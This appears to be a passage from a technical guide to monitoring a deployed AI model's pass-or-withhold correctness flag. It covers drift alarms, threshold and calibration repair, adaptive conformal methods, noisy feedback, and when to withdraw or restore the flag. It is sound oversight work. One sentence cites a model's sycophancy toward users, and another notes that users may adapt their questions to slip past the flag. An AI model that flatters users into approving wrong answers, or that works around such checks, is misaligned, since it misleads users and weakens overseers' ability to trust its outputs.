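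The directed samples must stay out of the main test, which checks the average error rate over all passed answers. A group of difficult questions may have 5% errors even when the overall rate is within the limit, and adding extra answers from that group would cause a false alarm. The main test also needs its 100 random answers in weeks when every signal looks normal, because a change such as the bank's new time limit may not affect any of the signals.

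The signals that take little work to monitor can be sensitive, because a false alarm leads to only a few extra audits. The weekly pass rate of 82.5% varies by about 0.35 points by chance, so a change of more than one point is worth investigating. Checking 30 answers to do so would take five hours. Detecting small rises sooner across all traffic takes more work. With 300 random audits a week, the overseer could detect a rise to 3% in about one month instead of three, but the audits would take 50 hours a week instead of 17.

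## Repairing or withdrawing a flag that no longer holds

After an alarm, the overseer has to decide how to respond. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) notes that most monitoring of deployed models stops at the alarm without specifying a response. The right response depends on which part of the flag has failed.

### Matching the response to the failure

The first step is to limit the damage, either by switching to a stricter threshold or by sending every answer to a person. The overseer then labels a fresh random sample. In case the standard of correctness has changed, experts should also relabel some old answers under the current one. The results point to one of four responses:

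| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The score still ranks answers well, but too many wrong ones pass | Move the threshold |
| The score still ranks answers well, but its values no longer match how often answers are correct | Refit the map from score to probability |
| Correct and wrong answers get similar scores | Rebuild the signal |
| No threshold meets the limit, or nobody can obtain trustworthy labels | Withdraw the flag and review everything |

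Recalibration barely changes how the score ranks outputs, so it matters only if somebody reads the score as a probability or sets the threshold based on the consequences of each kind of error. If an update caused the failure, restoring the old model may be quicker than repairing the flag.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stricter threshold keeps errors within a set limit when the data shift. They trained two open models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, to choose among fixed options. They certified one threshold on familiar tasks and another on two extra tasks that stood in for future shifts. Their system uses the stricter of the two after an alarm or when an input looks unfamiliar. The error rate among passed decisions exceeded the 10% limit in 4 of 27 tests on shifted data for the smaller model and in 6 for the larger one. Using the stricter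 threshold for every input reduced these counts to 3 and 2, but the share of the larger model's decisions that passed fell from 60% to 53%. The researchers found this rule only after looking at the results, so it still needs confirmation.

Moving the threshold could achieve little on two of the new tasks, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types and financial tweets into 20. Even among the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions, 30% to 60% were wrong. With a 5% error limit, the system usually failed to certify any threshold and withheld nearly everything, which kept it within the limit but made it useless.

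### What remapping a score can fix

Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, work out how much an overseer can gain by refitting the map. They call their framework RADAR, for Repair, Adopt, and Diagnose After Recalibration. It splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = outcome noise + information hidden by the score + mapping error.

Remapping the scores changes only the mapping error, which is the average squared gap between each score and the accuracy of the answers that receive it. It doesn't change outcome noise or hidden information. Outcome noise is the uncertainty that would remain even if a predictor used everything known about the question and the answer. Hidden information is the variation in the chance of being correct among answers with the same score.

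Suppose every answer gets a score of 0.8 and 80% are correct. The other 20% are time conversions, which the assistant always gets wrong by confusing minutes with hours. The ECE is zero, and the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Anyone who looked at the questions could predict every error, so the whole 0.16 is hidden information. If the scores had all been 0.9, the Brier score would have been 0.17. Remapping them to 0.8 would have removed the 0.01 of mapping error, but the flag would still have had to pass either every answer or none.

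In the 800-answer audit used earlier to set the threshold, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score from 0.067 to 0.058, so the mapping error was about 0.009. We can't tell from the scores and labels alone how much of the remaining 0.058 is noise and how much a better signal could remove.

A map that must preserve the order of the scores can leave some additional error. In the earlier isotonic regression example, two groups that were 70% and 60% correct both received a score of 0.65. Each is five points off, which adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the Brier score of those answers.

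### Repairing a score without new labels

Refitting the map normally requires labels from after the shift. RADAR's repair method, PAIC, uses a probe's predictions instead:

1. Train a probe on labelled answers from before the shift.
2. Run the probe on unlabelled answers from after the shift.
3. Fit an isotonic map from the original score to the probe's predictions.
4. In use, apply only the map to the original score, without running the probe.

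The probe can be wrong about individual answers as long as its errors average out at each score. In the time example, a probe that predicted 0.8 for every answer would produce the right map even though it detected no errors. A constant bias does lasting harm because it doesn't average out. Dey and colleagues simulated three probes with the same average squared error. The repair was nearly perfect with the two whose errors cancelled out. The third was always off by 8 percentage points, and the repair left an excess error of 0.0064, or 0.08².

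More unlabelled answers can't remove such a bias. An overseer should expect one when the facts change. For example, a probe trained before the bank shortened its time limit would probably still rate "120 days" as correct.

Dey and colleagues tested PAIC on two models with 3 billion parameters, after shifts in difficulty, task and subject. With 500 unlabelled questions from the new data, PAIC reduced the average squared error by 5% to 16% compared with a map fitted to the old labels. Using the probe's own predictions worked even better in all six cases, so that is the better option for an overseer who can run the probe on live answers.

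In a related test on harder maths problems, the repair improved Llama's scores overall but made them worse on prealgebra, and it didn't help Qwen. When the researchers changed only the presentation of some inventory puzzles, PAIC did worse than a map fitted with labels for the new presentation.

### Deciding whether to adopt a repair

Agreement with the probe is a poor reason to adopt a repaired score, because the probe may be wrong. In one simulation, a biased probe ranked the worse of two scores higher, and correcting the comparison with true labels reversed the ranking. RADAR therefore requires fresh labels before adopting a repaired score and uses a betting test like the one for alarms. In this test, the stake grows when the repaired score has a smaller squared error than the original.

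Suppose the original score is always 0.9, the repaired one is always 0.8, and 80% of the answers are correct. The repair reduces the squared error by 0.17 on each wrong answer and increases it by 0.03 on each correct one. If no score moves by more than 0.1, the squared error can't change by more than 0.1 × (2 − 0.1) = 0.19. With a bet of 0.25, the stake is multiplied by

1 + 0.25 × (reduction in squared error)/0.19,

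which is 1.22 for a wrong answer and 0.96 for a correct one. On average, the stake needs about 370 labelled answers to reach 20, the level for 95% confidence. With three candidate repairs, the level would be 60. Dey and colleagues average the results of five bet sizes, so nobody has to guess the best one, but the overseer must fix the number of labels in advance.

In 47,400 replayed comparisons, this test adopted a better score 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a more conventional test that used a confidence bound. Neither test appeared to adopt a worse score. Most of the adopted candidates were predictors that used the richer features directly, which again favours a better signal over a new map.

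A lower squared error doesn't always lead to better decisions. One test accepted answers that scored at least 0.9. The repair moved Qwen's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of accepted answers fell from 73% to zero. In 23 of 24 other comparisons, thresholds set on the repaired score gave a higher total penalty for reviews and errors than thresholds set directly on the original score with the same labels. An overseer who needs only a pass-or-withhold label should therefore adjust the threshold before trying to repair the score. The experiments mostly used small models, and language models graded some of the answers, so larger systems may behave differently.

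Saeed and colleagues apply a similar test to updates of the model itself. An update goes live only if it does significantly better on held-out new cases and loses no more than five points of accuracy on old ones. Otherwise the system goes back to the previous version. The smaller model ended up more accurate with this method than with any other training method they compared, but the larger one scored 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than with the other methods because the test rejected useful updates.

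### Looking for the errors that remain

After a repair, RADAR checks whether the remaining errors follow a pattern. For each answer, the residual is the outcome minus the score. In the time example, the residual is −0.8 for every conversion and +0.2 for every other answer, with an average of zero across all answers.

The audit takes pairs of answers to different questions, multiplies their residuals, and gives more weight to pairs that are similar. The product is 0.64 for two conversions, 0.04 for two other answers, and −0.16 for a mixed pair. If all pairs have equal weight, the average product is zero. If pairs of the same kind have weight 1 and mixed pairs have weight 0, the average is 0.2² × 0.64 + 0.8² × 0.04 = 0.051. An average clearly above what chance would produce shows that similar questions have errors in the same direction.

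Several answers to one question often share a mistake, so RADAR treats each question as one unit and never multiplies together residuals from the same question. In seven tests on calibrated scores, the audit gave false alarms 4.9% to 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The audit can find only the patterns that its measure of similarity picks up. A measure based on question length might miss the time conversions, so finding no pattern wouldn't show that the errors are random.

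### Rebuilding the signal

If the audit finds such a pattern, the overseer needs a signal based on it. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) keeps the old model in place and trains a second model to predict when the old one will be wrong. This takes fewer labels than retraining the old model. The second model can use the question, the old model's probabilities and internal features, and how far the question is from familiar inputs.

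The method uses part of a small labelled sample from the new population to train the second model and the rest to calibrate the result. It produces sets of possible answers, but an overseer can split the labels for a flag in the same way. With 800 newly labelled answers from the assistant, 400 could train a new probe and 400 could certify its threshold. Only about 40 of the training answers would be wrong, so adding wrong answers that reviewers have found among the withheld ones would help.

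The method requires no assumption about how the population changed, but future inputs must resemble the new sample. The basic guarantee holds on average across all inputs. A second version also gives a guarantee for groups of inputs that differ in how reliable the old model is on them, but this guarantee weakens when the second model puts inputs in the wrong group. If a group makes up 20% of inputs and the second model misplaces 2% of all inputs, the guaranteed coverage for that group falls from 90% to 79% (90 − 1.1 × 2/20 × 100).

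### Updating the threshold continuously

These repairs all assume that the system will stay stable for a while afterwards. In Gibbs and Candès (2021), *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the threshold instead moves a little after every labelled output. The original method adjusts sets of possible answers. For a flag, the update can be

new threshold = old threshold + 0.05 × (*e* − 0.02),

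where *e* is 1 if the output passed and was wrong, and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer that passes raises the threshold by 0.049, and any other output lowers it by 0.001.

The guarantee follows from adding up the changes:

1. If *k* of the first *T* outputs passed and were wrong, the threshold has moved by 0.05 × (*k* − 0.02*T*).
2. Scores don't exceed 1, so nothing can pass while the threshold is above 1. The last rise must have started from 1 or below, so the threshold never exceeds 1.049.
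3. From a starting value of 0.5, the threshold can therefore rise by at most 0.549, and *k* can be at most 0.02*T* + 0.549/0.05, or 0.02*T* + 11.

The share of outputs that passed and were wrong is at most about 3.1% after 1,000 outputs and at most 2.1% after 10,000. These bounds require no assumptions about the questions, the assistant or the quality of the score, so they hold through any shift as long as the labels are right.

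The guarantee holds only on average over time, so it allows bad stretches. For example, the first 11 answers could all be wrong and still pass. The threshold would then be at 1.039, and the flag would withhold roughly the next 40 answers, good or bad. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

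The average also covers all outputs, including withheld ones, so it doesn't limit the error rate among passed outputs to 2%. Suppose a fault makes the score useless while 10% of outputs are still wrong. The rule would end up passing about 20% of outputs. Wrong outputs that passed would then make up 2% of all outputs, as intended, but 10% of the passed ones.

The threshold also needs a floor. If only 1% of outputs were wrong for a long time, passing everything would keep errors below the target, and the threshold would keep falling. After about 11,000 outputs it would be near −5, and more than 100 wrong outputs would have to pass before the flag withheld anything again. A floor of 0 prevents this without weakening the bound, and it limits the wrong outputs that can pass to at most 40 in any stretch of 1,000.

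The rule needs a label for every passed output, but not for withheld ones, since their *e* is always 0. In the running example, labeling every passed output would take 1,650 hours of review a week, which defeats the purpose of the flag. The overseer could instead apply the rule only to a random sample of 100 outputs a week. The bound would then cover the audited outputs, and it would take ten weeks to audit the first 1,000.

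### Limiting errors among passed outputs

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) describes a method that, with high probability, limits the error among released outputs at every point in time. The bound is the target plus an allowance for drift and a margin that roughly halves each time the number of released outputs quadruples. Withholding outputs doesn't reduce the margin. The operator has to set the allowance at least as high as the actual drift, which is hard to know in advance. One version discards its certifications at fixed times and starts again to limit the risk from old evidence.

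*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that such guarantees depend on which outputs are labeled. If only passed outputs are labeled and the data can shift in any way, some sequence of inputs can make any method that passes anything exceed its limit. For example, if a flag has withheld all complaints for a month, there are no labels from that month to show whether it is now safe to pass them.

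In the paper's experiments, a fixed threshold and adaptive conformal inference exceeded the target error rate in 14 of 16 transfers to new data. A monitor that received labels for withheld outputs as well as passed ones never did. Where the target was achievable, that monitor passed 65% to 97% of inputs, but the targets in those cases were 10% and 40%, much looser than 2%.

### Learning from users' ratings

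Many systems receive only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers that users see. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, propose ExAUL for this case. For each question, it picks a threshold at random from a grid, favoring thresholds that have done well. The method penalizes a threshold for withholding an answer, and penalizes it more for passing a wrong one.

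One rating can provide evidence about many thresholds. If an answer with a score of 0.75 passes at a threshold of 0.7 and the user marks it wrong, it would also have passed at 0.6 and 0.5, so the method penalizes all three thresholds. Lee, Jung and Park prove that this makes the method learn about as fast as one that receives the full correct answer every time. The number of wrong answers it passes beyond the target grows only with the square root of the number of questions.

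That allowance is still large for a strict limit. In one week of the running example, 2% of the 9,900 passed answers is 198 errors. With the suggested penalty weight, a term unrelated to learning allows about 90 more, which raises the bound to 2.9% before adding the errors allowed for learning.

The theory allows the questions to depend on everything the system has done before, but not on the threshold it is about to use. It also assumes that every passed answer gets a rating. Real users rate only some answers, and they may approve of wrong ones, as OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy showed.

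### When the feedback is wrong

Adaptive conformal inference relies on correct labels. If reviewers miss 40% of the wrong answers that pass, the rule keeps the recorded share of wrong answers at 2%, but the true share is 0.02/0.6, or 3.3%. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct answers, the false reports amount to 1.6% of all outputs, and the rule raises the threshold until the flag passes far fewer answers.

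Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, prove that the damage depends partly on the difference between the numbers of missed errors and false reports, because the two push the threshold in opposite directions. They propose two remedies:

- **Filtering** ignores reports that can't be true. While a flag's threshold is above 1, nothing passes, so any report of a passed error must be false. This removes only the most obvious mistakes.
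- **Active compensation** also estimates how often the feedback is wrong. The system occasionally gives an output whose verdict it knows in advance, such as a set that contains every possible answer, and checks the report.

If a share *p* of reports is wrong, the second method in effect replaces each report (1 for an error, 0 for no error) with (report − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*). With *p* = 0.1, a reported error counts as 1.125 and a report of no error as −0.125. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction for a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 1 − *p*. With enough test cases, the wrong reports no longer bias the average.

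This version assumes that mistakes in the feedback are independent and that accepting a wrong answer is as likely as rejecting a correct one. Neither assumption is realistic for human reviewers, who may accept many convincing errors but reject few correct answers. An overseer can measure the two error rates separately by giving reviewers some answers that experts have already checked. A second version covers long runs of mistakes, such as those from a stuck sensor, and tests the feedback once at the start of each block.

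### Paying for labels

In many set-ups, people check only the withheld answers. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study a strict version of this problem, in which the system can give its own prediction or ask for the correct answer, but not both. Their method, OCPQ, asks for the correct answer on a random fraction *T*^(−1/3) of *T* inputs. Each correct answer also stands in for the inputs without one, so the method gives it a weight of one over that fraction and updates every possible threshold.

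For one week of 12,000 outputs, the fraction is 4.4%, or about 520 labels. For a year of 624,000 outputs, it is 1.2%, or about 140 labels a week, which is close to the 100 weekly audits in the alarm plan. Choosing cleverly which inputs to label doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee.

However, the guarantee is much too loose for a 2% limit. It concerns the expected share of inputs for which the system's set of answers contains the right one. With 11 possible thresholds, the formula from Skalse and colleagues allows this share to fall short of its target by up to 4.1/*T*^(1/3), which is 18 percentage points over a week and 4.8 over a year. Performance may be much better in practice. The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of inputs doesn't depend on the system's behaviour, so it doesn't cover users who adapt their questions to get past the flag.

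### When the mix of inputs is unknown

The earlier reweighting of the bank's old labels assumed the overseer knew the new share of complaints. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) estimates that share with a classifier that predicts which group each unlabelled input belongs to. One version sets a threshold for each input, and another averages the predictions over a batch and sets one threshold for the whole batch.

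The version with separate thresholds requires a classifier that is either perfect or calibrated within every possible mix of groups, while the batch version requires only that the average prediction be right in every mix. This weaker requirement can also fail: if complaints rise to 40% of messages but the classifier puts them at 30%, reweighting gives an estimated error among passed outputs of 5.7%, when the true figure is 8.0%. The overseer can check the classifier by having someone sort a few hundred recent messages by type, which is much faster than checking whether the answers are correct.

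Like any reweighting of old labels, both versions can fail if a new group appears or something changes within a group. Wang, Bakman and colleagues also experimented with giving more weight to old inputs that resemble the new one. This method needs no predefined groups, but they offer no guarantee for it.

### When to withdraw the flag

Withdrawing the flag means much more review work. In the running example, people spend 350 hours a week reviewing the 2,100 withheld answers. Reviewing all 12,000 would take 2,000 hours a week. An organisation without that capacity should decide beforehand which answers it would delay, which it would discard and whether it could restore an earlier version of the assistant.

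The overseer should stop using the flag if any of these conditions holds:

- The main alarm has sounded, and nobody can trace the fault to a group of answers that the system can withhold separately.
- The assistant or the standard of correctness has changed in a way that makes the old labels irrelevant, and there are no new ones.
- A fresh audit, large enough to certify a strict threshold, finds none that meets the limit.
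- The random audits have stopped, or reviewers fail to find known errors.
- The flag costs more than it saves.

The last condition is easy to estimate. If a review costs $10 and an error costs $500, passing an answer with a 1% chance of being wrong saves $10 and adds an expected error cost of $5, for a net saving of $5. A hundred audits a week cost $1,000, so the flag has to pass more than 200 answers a week to save more than its monitoring costs.

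Lamaakal and colleagues use a stricter condition. Their controller labels a random sample of recent outputs and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. While the bound is below the limit, the system stays in service and may make minor repairs such as recalibration. Once the bound exceeds the limit, people take over, and the controller moves on to restoring an old model or retraining. In tests on medical images, images in several styles and simulated data, the system almost never exceeded the error limit while in service.

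If that rule relied on one week's 100 audits, it would keep the flag in the running example out of service permanently, because the upper bound is 3.0% even when the audits find no errors, and the limit is 2%. With a limit this low and few labels, a betting alarm is the practical rule for withdrawal, since it keeps the flag in use until there is evidence that it has failed. The controller's upper bound is the better rule for deciding when to return the flag to use, because it requires evidence that the flag works.

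### When to return it to service

While people review everything, the overseer gets labels for answers that the flag would have passed as well as for those it would have withheld. The repaired flag can run in the background during this time, hidden from the reviewers so that it doesn't influence their verdicts. The overseer should return it to service only when:

1. Somebody has found the cause of the failure and fixed it or, if the cause remains unknown, the flag has worked in the background for several weeks.
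2. The upper bound on the error among passed outputs is below 2%, on labels that nobody used for the repair.
3. Important groups, such as complaints, have no sign of a much higher error rate.

One week of full review should be enough for a threshold with a true error rate of 1.5% and a pass rate of 75%, since the upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.7% with 9,000 passed answers. If the true error rate were the flag's usual 1.8%, the bound after one week would be just over 2.0%, so the overseer would need about two weeks.

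Repeated attempts to qualify a flag make it more likely that a bad one will qualify by luck. The overseer can allow a 2.5% risk of this error on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous allowance on each later one, which keeps the total below 5%. Lamaakal and colleagues also require a minimum wait between major interventions such as retraining, because each takes time to carry out and check. A similar wait before loosening the threshold would give the new alarm time to detect a failed repair while the flag is still passing relatively few answers.
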